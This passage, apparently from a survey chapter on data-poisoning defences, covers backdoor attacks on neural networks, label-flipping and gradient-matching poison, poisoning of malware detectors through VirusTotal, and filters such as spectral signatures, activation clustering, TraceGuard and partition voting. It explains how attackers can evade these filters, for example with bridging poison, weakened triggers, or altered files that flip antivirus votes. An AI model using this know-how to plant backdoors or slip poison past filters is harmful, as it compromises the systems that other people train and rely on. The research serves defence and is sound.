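Ding and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the largest cluster is exactly the clean data. The clean examples must come from one connected region with a smooth boundary and fill it densely, and every poisoned example must lie farther than some distance δ from that region. How many clean examples this takes depends on the data's intrinsic dimension ρ. Roughly, ρ is the number of independent ways in which the examples can vary. Photographs of one object on a turntable, for instance, have an intrinsic dimension of about 1, however many pixels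 they contain. Formally, ρ is the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of half the radius can always cover the data inside any ball. If Δ is the width of the region, the theorem asks for at least about

(Δ/δ)^(2ρ)

examples, leaving out other factors, some of which also grow with ρ. With Δ/δ = 10, this is 10,000 examples for ρ = 2 and 10 billion for ρ = 5. Ding and colleagues consider the bound overly conservative, because it guarantees perfect removal and a filter can protect a model without that.

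The total number of features does not appear in the bound. This refines Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation that irrelevant features leave the attacker more room. Extra features that only repeat information already in the data do not raise ρ, so they should do little harm to this filter.

Experiments on artificial data supported the theory. Ding and colleagues generated two classes on curved surfaces and used the complexity of the surfaces as a rough indicator of intrinsic dimension. Under the min-max attack, making the surfaces more complex reduced most defences' accuracy much more than adding features did. As the share of poison rose, DBSCAN's accuracy stayed much steadier than that of the other defences. Ding and colleagues also measured the F1 score, which combines the share of removed examples that were poisoned with the share of the poison that the filter removed, and is 1 for a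 perfect filter. The loss and neighbour filters scored below 0.1, while DBSCAN scored higher than the sphere and slab.

These tests provide little evidence of how DBSCAN would perform against an attacker who knows the defender uses it, since Koh and colleagues had designed the min-max attack against other filters. Such an attacker could use a line of poisoned examples to connect the rest to the clean data. If the minimum count is 5, spacing the line's examples r/3 apart gives each one in the middle six neighbours within r, enough to make it a core point. A line that starts at the edge of the clean data therefore belongs to the main cluster. With 124 poisoned examples, the attacker could use 30 for a line about 10r long and put the other 94 at its far end, where the filter would keep them. To stop this, the defender could add a sphere filter or choose a higher minimum count, but a higher count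 also removes more clean examples from sparse regions.

If the classes overlap, an attacker may not even need a bridge, because poison can then do harm while staying close to the clean data of its assigned class. Ding and colleagues justify the distance δ on the grounds that flipping a label moves an example across the gap between the classes, which assumes there is a gap. They doubted that the assumption would carry over to regression, which has no such gap.

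## Backdoors in neural networks and filters on internal features, from 2018

Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to raise a spam filter's error rate, which its users would eventually notice. A backdoor does no harm until the network receives an input containing the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a network that reads American road signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network for the victim, but they planted the backdoor mainly by poisoning the training data, which an outsider can also do.

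### How a network learns a trigger

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 images of ordinary stop signs, and an attacker adds 100 images of stop signs with a sticker on them, all labelled "speed limit". The sign's shape and colour are strong evidence for "stop", and the network needs this evidence to classify the ordinary signs. Only the sticker distinguishes the other 100. The network's last step adds up the evidence, so if the shape and colour contribute 5 points for "stop", training must give the sticker more than 5 points for "speed limit" for the network to learn the attacker's label. The sticker then outweighs the shape and colour of other stop signs too, including ones the network has never seen.

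Ordinary test images have no sticker, so the points for stickers do not affect them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training photographs each. They added 250 mislabelled images with a trigger to one class, about 0.5% of the whole training set. In several tests, the network then gave the attacker's label to over 90% of test images with the trigger, which could be a single coloured pixel. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 92% and 93% with or without the poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that succeeded every time with 1% poison, and warns that a developer might prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

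Defences that measure an example's effect on accuracy, such as RONI, do not help against backdoors. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the defender has no inputs containing the trigger and so cannot measure the harm.

### From pixels to internal features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers a from the layer before and computes a new list

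φ(Wa + b)

where training sets the weights W and b, and φ is a simple non-linear function. These lists are the network's internal features, or activations. In an image classifier, the first layers typically respond to edges and the last ones to the properties that decide the class.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. Two photographs of birds differ by far more than that, so Tran and colleagues could not detect the trigger in the raw pixels, even when it always appeared in the same place. It stands out much more in the network's internal features, because training has to make it outweigh the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits. Their method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy using internal features, but only 58.6% using pixels.

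A filter that protects an average can still work if it misses poison that looks like clean data, but a filter against backdoors has to remove enough poisoned examples to keep the network from learning the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues applied the spectral filter from robust statistics to internal features, one class at a time:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the features R(x) of every example x at a late layer, and compute their average R̄.
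3. Find the direction v in which the features vary most, and score each example by ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
4. Drop the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is assumed to have added, and train a new network on the rest.

They proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two averages is at least

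6σ² / ε

then some threshold along v has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it. For ε = 5% the averages must lie about 11σ apart, and for 1% about 24σ. Rarer poison therefore has to stand out more before the guarantee applies.

The table shows four of the tests with 250 poisoned images. Success is the share of test images containing the trigger to which the network assigned the attacker's label.

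| Attacker's label | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after filtering | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter removed more poison where the network had learned the trigger better, as expected if learning the trigger makes the poison stand out. It stopped the attack even when it missed 57 poisoned images, because these were too few for the retrained network to learn the trigger. Simpler statistics, such as the lengths of the feature vectors, did worse because they overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images. Robust training methods similar to SEVER did not detect the poison reliably.

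The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned and remove the same number from every class, since any class could be the target. With a guess of 500 poisoned images per class, the procedure removes 750 of the 5,000 images in each clean class. This barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss might be larger on a dataset with rare subgroups.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues looked for groups instead of a direction. For each class, they took the activations of the last hidden layer, compressed them to ten numbers per example and split the examples into two groups with k-means. This method assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The idea is that the network classifies clean and poisoned examples the same way but uses different features. A real speed limit sign activates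 the features of a speed limit sign, whereas a poisoned stop sign activates those of both a stop sign and the sticker.

Since k-means always produces two groups, the defender must still decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and then have it classify that group. The defender divides the number of examples the network assigns to their labeled class by the number it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio below 1 suggests poison. Poisoned groups had ratios of at most 0.13, and clean ones at least 3.5. Another test, which needs less computation, compares the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually close to 15/85, while the smaller group in a clean class held at least 30% of the examples.

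The method found all the poisoned road signs, and all the poisoned film reviews in a test where the trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked when the target class combined the digits 7, 8 and 9, although k-means might have been expected to separate the digits from each other rather than the poisoned images from the clean ones. A developer can check the result by eye, because the average image of the suspicious "speed limit" group shows a stop sign with a sticky note.

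Both filters assume that poison is a minority within its class. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, tested an attack that breaks this assumption. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of assorted words and labelled them "left". The training set had 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so poison made up 60% of the class, though only about 6% of the whole dataset. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time with the 1,600 or so poisoned recordings that remained.

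Thebaud and colleagues then trained a separate network on the recordings without their labels, so that the false labels could not influence its features. They divided the recordings into 1,000 clusters by these features and dropped every recording whose label was not the most common one in its cluster. This removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.25%. The clap was quiet, so a poisoned recording still resembled other recordings of the same word, and its label "left" differed from most of theirs. The method would not work against poison with correct labels.

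### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can miss poison when clean data vary strongly in a direction other than the one in which the poison is shifted. Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of the class is poison, shifted by 8 along B. The poison raises the variance along B from 1 to about 4, but the variance along A is 100, so the filter scores the examples along A and misses the poison.

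Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with SPECTRE, which first rescales the features so that clean data would have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance is then 1 along A and 4 along B, and the poison becomes visible. Rescaling by the ordinary variances, which include the poison, would make both variances 1, so SPECTRE uses robust estimates of the clean variances and covariances. In the original experiments, it removed backdoors that the earlier filters had missed.

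SPECTRE's later results are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against distillation, a technique that compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. The researchers helped SPECTRE by specifying which class to search. It separated the poison on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%.

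### Poison that does not stand apart

Some attacks weaken the separation by making the trigger harder to see. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering has trouble with one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used correctly labelled images in which the trigger is not visible. The researchers gave the spectral filter the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to flag about 135 images. Picking that many at random would have caught around 15 poisoned images. For most pairs of classes the filter caught none, and in the best case it caught almost half.

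Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defence, because the attacker would have to produce data whose activations look clean in a network that the defender designs and trains. In 2020, Tan and Shokri assumed instead that the attacker controls the training. Their attacker trains a second network to tell poisoned features from clean ones, and trains the main network to keep the backdoor while producing features that the second network can't tell apart. Spectral signatures and activation clustering could then no longer reliably separate poisoned data from clean data. The attack matters to anyone who downloads a finished model, but less to a defender who filters data and trains the model in-house.

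Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker doesn't need to control training to weaken filters on internal features. In a standard attack, every training image with the trigger has the attacker's label, so the network can rely on the trigger alone. They also put the trigger on some other images but left those labels correct. The network then has to combine the trigger with other evidence, which keeps its features closer to those of clean images. They used a weaker or partial trigger in the training data and the full one during the attack, so the backdoor still worked. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE became less effective, and often failed completely.

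### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every filter needs an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Suppose 5% of the dog photographs in a dataset include a tennis ball and no other photographs do. A network will learn that tennis balls indicate dogs. An attacker who wanted tennis balls to trigger the answer "dog" could have added exactly the same photographs, so no procedure that looks only at the data can tell whether there has been an attack.

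*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that work like triggers in models trained without poison, and applied them to images. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets that included these images from entirely clean sets, and rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

Defenders can respond by stating their assumption openly and choosing one that is hard to violate without weakening the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one whose examples do most to reinforce one another, and built a detector with a guarantee under that assumption. An attacker can evade it with a weaker trigger, but that trigger may fail more often. A defender can also use knowledge from outside the dataset. A person looking at Chen and colleagues' average image knows that a stop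 sign is not a speed limit sign, even if it is labelled as one. This works for mislabelled examples, but the tennis-ball photographs would pass because each one does show a dog.

### Correctly labelled poison for a single target

Some attackers want only one particular image misclassified and cannot choose any labels. An early method, feature collision, slightly alters a correctly labelled image, such as one of a dog, until its internal features match those of the target, such as a particular photograph of an otter. A network that learns to classify the altered image as a dog will then classify the otter as a dog too. But the altered image lies among otters in feature space. In 2019, Peri and colleagues used this mismatch to stop feature collision and a related attack, by dropping every example whose label differs from that of most of its nearest neighbours in that space.

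Feature collision also depends on a network whose features are already nearly fixed, and it rarely works if the victim trains one from scratch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, solved this problem by matching gradients instead of features. Let g be the gradient that the target would produce if it appeared in the training set with the false label, and let p be the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker adjusts the pixels of these images to maximise

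(g·p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Each training step that reduces the loss on the poisoned images then also teaches the network the false label, although the target itself never appears in the data.

The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, and accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images was enough for 80% success, and no pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. Preparing the ImageNet poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for an earlier method.

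Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training images poisoned. All 2,000 poisoned images belonged to one class of 5,000 images. Dropping the most unusual 10% of that class removed 248 poisoned images, while a random choice would have removed 200. Dropping 20% removed 467, compared with 400 for a random choice. The poisoned images were about as far from the centre of their class as the clean ones, and they did not cluster around the target as they do in feature collision attacks.

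Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, filter training examples by their gradients. They found that the attack needed only about 8% of the poisoned images when the victim trained from scratch. Small pixel changes can bring only a few images close enough to the target's gradient, and the gradients of these images end up far from those of the rest of their class and from each other. Their defence, EPIC, repeatedly groups the gradients of each class during training and drops any example that is alone in its group.

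In tests with 1% poison, EPIC reduced the attack's success from 45% to 1%, but also reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. With a milder setting, success was 2.3% and accuracy was 92.5%. Spectral signatures reduced success to 10% and activation clustering to 11%, so the older filters also helped against this weaker version of the attack. Nearest-neighbour filtering reduced success only from 25% to 21% in a shorter training run. Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about EPIC. Such an attacker would need several effective poisoned images with similar gradients throughout training, which they expect would take a lot of computation.

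### TraceGuard

Many newer models learn from images paired with text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters these pairs before any training, using fixed, public image and text encoders, so the poison has no influence on the features. The method assumes that an effective attack needs many examples that push the model towards the same behaviour, even if each one looks innocent, and that this shared purpose should leave traces in the dataset.

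TraceGuard computes six features for each image-text pair. One is the average similarity between the pair's text and the texts of the ten images in the dataset most similar to its own. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat scores low, because its neighbours have captions about dogs. Other features measure how common a phrase is across the dataset, or how much better a text would fit its image's neighbours without one phrase. The method combines these features into five rankings and counts the rankings in which each pair is in the top 10%.

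The defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison. For various shares p of the dataset, TraceGuard takes the most suspicious pairs and computes c, their average count minus the average count of all the other pairs. It then chooses the p that maximises

p(c − 2)

For example, it ranks the top 20% with c = 2.5 (a value of 0.10) above the top 5% with c = 3.5 (0.075). It then checks whether a smaller or differently chosen set, such as all the pairs that share a suspicious phrase, stands out more.

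Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After filtering with TraceGuard, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. One attack worked almost as well as before, although TraceGuard had removed 91% of its poison.

The adaptive quota helps most when there is a lot of poison. In one attack that poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the dataset, including all the poison, and cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4%. A fixed quota of 5% left it at 97.6%. But when Li and colleagues reduced the poison in the same attack to less than 5% of the data, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data and none of the poison. In another attack, TraceGuard found all the poison when it made up 10% of the data. When it made up 20%, TraceGuard found only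 3.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Cutting a ranking at the true share of poison would have reduced the success rate to 0.01%. The poison was therefore detectable from the features, and TraceGuard failed because it selected the wrong set to remove.

The filter also removes clean data. It dropped between 5% and 10% of the pairs in datasets without poison, and 20% in an unpoisoned mixture of several sources. Within the mixture, it dropped 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% from another. Natural repetition can look like a coordinated attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies.

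Li and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard. In one case, the attackers changed both images and texts until the filter found only 1% of the poison, but this cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. In another case, the attackers used two alternative wordings instead of one, which did not weaken the attack. The share of poison that TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

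## Malware detectors trained on shared samples, from 2015

Developers train malware detectors on programs uploaded by strangers, some of whom write malware. A commercial detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Security companies often get these files from shared services such as Google's VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and have more than 70 antivirus engines scan it.

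### Labelling by vote

VirusTotal reports each antivirus engine's verdict, and people who build training sets usually label a file by counting the engines that flag it as malicious. In EMBER, a public collection of 1.1 million Windows programs, at least 40 engines had flagged every file labelled malicious. Other researchers have required only one, three or four engines, or half of them.

The engines rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. The detectors trained on their votes instead summarise the whole file in a list of features, such as its size and structure.

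An attacker can get a file into a training set by uploading it but cannot set its label, so the attacker must either accept the correct label or mislead the antivirus engines that assign it. The file may also have to remain a working program. With their tool, Severi and colleagues could reliably change only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features. Harmless programs altered this way kept their correct label in every trial, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware could still do harm. This limits attackers who want to use the altered malware later, but a file doesn't need to run just to enter a training set.

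### Attempts to corrupt shared malware data

In 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab tested whether its competitors copied its verdicts. It marked harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies flagged them too, according to a Reuters report reprinted by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Reuters gives the number of files as ten, while Kaspersky Lab (2015) gives it as 20. The head of a competitor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test with two slightly altered clean files. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later.

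*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia of Microsoft, 2013) describes real attacks. Someone altered about 300 harmless files to look malicious and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal in March and April 2013. Many antivirus companies passed the files on and wrote signatures for them, and Microsoft's product then raised a false alarm on clean code. About 2,000 junk files followed. Two crafted files reached the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, because it trusted the companies that supplied its samples.

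In August 2015, Reuters reported a claim by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had secretly run such attacks on competitors for more than ten years. They said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly in retaliation for copying. The company denied this. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "complete nonsense" and described his company as a victim. He wrote that for several months in 2012 it had received altered copies of programs such as the gaming client Steam and stored them as malware. Its products then flagged the real developers' updates because they resembled the stored copies.

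Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft. It later published leaked emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, and his company replied that they might not be genuine. Several companies independently reported receiving altered files, which is good evidence that attacks took place, but none publicly identified the attacker. AVG's former technology chief said altered files had arrived in waves for about four years and stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine, though the attackers may also have lost interest.

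These attacks mainly corrupted signature databases, but a later case may have affected learned models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry from 2020 called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that someone had uploaded many samples of one ransomware family in a short time. The samples had identical compile times and code that was 74% to 98% similar, because the uploader had used a tool that automatically rewrites programs. Some would not run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the family. An earlier description, the Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, also says that the samples poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. Neither description names a model that performed worse as a result, and the uploader may only have been testing which variants escaped detection.

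### Ordinary label errors

Engines also make accidental mistakes and often disagree, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, which surveys 115 papers that use VirusTotal. The easiest remedy is a suitable vote threshold. If each of 60 engines independently flags 2% of harmless files by mistake, requiring one vote for a malicious label mislabels 70% of harmless files, while requiring five mislabels 0.7%. In practice the benefit is smaller because companies copy each other's mistakes. A high threshold also labels new malware as harmless when few engines detect it yet.

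The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020) compared several thresholds on Android apps between July and November 2019. For a set of recent apps, requiring three or four votes gave more accurate labels than requiring one vote or half of all engines, but the accuracy of these thresholds fluctuated even within those four months. One reason is that VirusTotal keeps changing which engines it includes. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) therefore advises researchers to rescan their files and then choose the threshold that currently works best. This helps with accidental errors, but in the Kaspersky and Dr.Web tests rescanning would have made the labels worse, because more companies had copied the false verdict by then.

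Another option is a learner that tolerates wrong labels. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that labels randomly chosen harmless Android apps as malicious. Because the apps are chosen at random and their features stay the same, the effect resembles one-sided label noise. The table shows how much malware three detectors caught when 10% of the harmless apps were mislabeled, with each detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

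| Detector | Correct labels | 10% of harmless apps mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Linear SVM | 92.4% | 74.6% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 56.6% |

Lan and colleagues then tried the nearest-neighbour filter that Peri and colleagues had used against feature collision. With 11 neighbours per example and false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless apps, the filter raised the neural network's detection rate by 20 percentage points but lowered that of the decision trees by 20. Even when no labels had been falsified, it reduced the share of malware caught by a detector that used a different set of features from 59% to 12%. A developer should therefore test such a filter with the actual detector before relying on it.

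### A backdoor in correctly labelled programs

Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a detector to overlook any malware that carries a trigger, which is a chosen combination of feature values. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless, and a detector trained on enough of them learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is safe.

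The poison consisted of 6,000 files, 1% of EMBER's 600,000 training examples. When the attacker could set any eight features freely, a detector based on decision trees caught less than 3% of the malware with the trigger, though a clean detector had caught all of it. The attacks were weaker when the attacker could change only the 17 features that the tool could alter in real programs. One such attacker, who could only query the detector, reduced detection to 45%.

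The researchers tested three filters on these more realistic attacks. Two of them, spectral signatures and clustering, had already been used on image classifiers. Spectral signatures looks for a direction in the data that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, and clustering looks for a dense group of poisoned examples. The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after few splits. The researchers ran all three on the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knows that the attacker will target important features.

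The table shows how many files each filter removed before the researchers retrained the decision trees. One attack used rare feature values, while the other copied combinations of values already found in harmless programs so that the poisoned files would resemble them.

| | Poison removed, rare values | Clean files removed | Poison removed, common values | Clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
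| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest removed all the poisoned files with rare values, along with about 4% of the 300,000 clean harmless files. Detection of malware with the trigger rose from 59% to 99%. But when the researchers ran the isolation forest on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed the 15% of files with the highest scores and caught slightly more poisoned files than the roughly 900 that a random 15% would have included. Clustering did better than chance but removed a third of the clean files. This loss could matter a lot, because developers rely on shared files partly to cover the variety of harmless software, including custom programs that few people use.

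None of the filters worked against poison with common values. The isolation forest removed about 3% of both the poisoned and the clean files, which is no better than chance, and the other two did worse. Using common values also weakened the attack, since the decision trees still caught 83% of the malware with the trigger even without a filter. The attack was stronger on other file types. With 1.5% poison, a detector for malicious PDF files caught only 21% of files with the trigger, and with 2% poison, an Android detector caught 43%.

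For a neural network trained on the Windows programs, spectral signatures seemed to help against the stealthy attack, with detection rising from 85% to 97%. But the filter had again removed only about 15% of the poison, so the improvement may be due to chance differences between training runs.

### Copies with false labels

Other attackers do want false labels, and get them by misleading the engines. Lan and colleagues showed that this is possible on the real VirusTotal service by uploading 160 harmless Android apps, altered so that engines would mistake them for malware. The engines flagged all of them, with an average of 13 votes out of 62. As a check, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had only unpacked and repacked, and no engine flagged any of these.

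The researchers then simulated an attack on TikTok by adding five slightly different copies of the app, all labelled malicious, to the training data. The copies made up about 0.015% of the data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, decision trees and a linear SVM flagged the genuine app in all ten runs, and a neural network flagged it in eight. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on the decision trees or the SVM. Detection of actual malware hardly changed.

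Like coordinated label flips, such copies get past the nearest-neighbour filter because they lie close together and share a false label. In a test with 100 copies, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a filter that used 11 neighbours, the attack still succeeded in 90% of runs against the linear SVM and in every run against the other four detectors.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Windows programs and to both false positives and false negatives. Small changes to a file can reverse the engines' verdicts while hardly affecting the features that a learned detector uses. An attacker can therefore create copies of a harmless program that engines label malicious, or copies of malware that they label harmless. A detector trained on these copies tends to misclassify the original.

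The researchers built their own labelling service from 13 engines and trained eight detectors that read programs in six ways, including as raw bytes, graphs and images. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added 100 poisoned files to the training data for each. The detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, and 98% when Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. The average F1 score on clean test files, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data for a single target and 3.7% for all 60.

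They then tested six defences. Five were filters, including spectral signatures, a loss filter and the sphere and slab filters, that dropped the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth split the training data among several models and combined their votes. This table shows the average share of targets that the detectors still misclassified.

| | Labels from 13 engines | Labels from Defender only |
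|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92% | 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 87% | 93% |
| Sphere and slab | 86% | 90% |
| Beatrix | 83% | 89% |
| Loss filter | 82% | 89% |
| SCAn | 84% | 93% |
| Vote of several models | 86% | 89% |

Some individual results were better, but they give no reason to expect the same protection elsewhere. SCAn, a statistical filter for finding backdoors in neural networks, cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 67% against a detector that represents programs as graphs. The loss filter cut it from 100% to 55% against a detector that turns files into images. Against another image-based detector, however, the attack's success rate rose slightly with the loss filter, from 88% to 92%. When the labels came from Defender, the attack's success rate against the first image detector was 88%.

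The filters missed poisoned files because they ranked too many clean files as more suspicious. Removing 5% of each class could have eliminated all the poisoned files, since each label had about 3,000 of them in a class of roughly 87,000 files. But the poisoned files closely resembled real programs, and each target had about 100 similar copies with the same label. A group of similar examples can look normal by its own statistics, as in the attacks by Koh and colleagues.

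The simulated labelling service made it easier to get malware labelled as harmless than it would be in practice. When Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9, enough for many common rules to label them malicious. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so most rules would still have labelled them correctly.

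### Stricter labels and provenance checks

Raising the threshold alone makes false malicious labels harder to cause but false harmless labels easier. With a threshold of ten detections, a harmless program with 26 is labelled malicious. With a threshold of 40, that program is labelled correctly, but malware with 29 detections is labelled harmless. A developer could instead use two thresholds, for example by accepting files as malicious at 40 or more detections and as harmless at two or fewer, and leaving out the rest. This would keep typical files from both VirusTotal tests out of the training set, but it would also exclude much new malware that only a few engines recognise.

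Yang and colleagues suggest further checks for files whose labels are disputed or change suddenly, such as running them in an isolated environment or having an analyst inspect them. Running a file can reveal that it does nothing harmful despite its malicious label. These checks take longer than counting votes, but a developer needs to do them only for those files.

They also recommend limiting how many similar files a training set may contain. In their tests, reducing the number of poisoned files per target from 100 to five lowered the attack's success rate under the 13-engine labels from 92% to 56%. A strict limit would therefore help, but it would not be enough by itself. It would also remove genuine versions of popular programs, which often resemble one another.

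None of these label rules would stop Severi and colleagues' backdoor, because its poisoned files are harmless and correctly labelled. Developers can record where each file came from and give less weight to anonymous uploads. After the 2013 attacks, Microsoft called for companies that share samples to attest to their sources, and stopped giving files automatic credit for other companies' detections. For well-known programs, developers can check the digital signature, which becomes invalid if someone alters the file. An attacker can still write a new harmless program, sign it and distribute it openly, so a known source doesn't prove that a file is safe to train on.

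## Guarantees from splitting the training data, from 2020

Yang and colleagues found that splitting the training files among several models and letting them vote did little to protect the malware detectors they tested, probably because 100 poisoned files per target were enough to reach every model. But against fewer poisoned examples, such a vote can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising poison, because it limits how much any single example can affect the result.

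### Partition voting

The micro-models of Cretu and colleagues voted on which traffic to keep for training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, let the models vote on the final answer instead:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
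3. Show a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one model. This would not hold if the rule assigned examples in order of arrival, because one early insertion would shift all the later examples into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed. The same part then always produces the same model.

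Suppose 50 models vote 31 to 19 for "cat" over "dog". At worst, each added poison turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and closes the gap by two. After five poisons the vote is 26 to 24, and "cat" still wins. A sixth makes it 25 to 25, and the answer then depends on the rule for ties. In general, if the winner has A votes and the runner-up B, the answer withstands

(A − B − t) / 2

added poisons, rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof makes no assumptions about the kind of model or what the poison looks like. Removing an example also counts as one change, but altering one counts as two, because the altered example may move to a different part.

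A defender can count these votes after training on data that may already contain poison, whereas the 2017 bound for filters requires clean data. If the vote is 31 to 19 and at most five training examples are poisoned, training without the poisoned examples would have given the same answer.

Five poisons are only 0.01% of 50,000 examples. Tests of filters typically used budgets of about 3%, or 1,500 poisons in a set of this size. Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands at most k/2 poisons, so the defender would need at least 3,000 models, each trained on about 16 examples. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added poisons at which half of the test images are still both classified correctly by the vote and covered by the certificate.

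| | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisons withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

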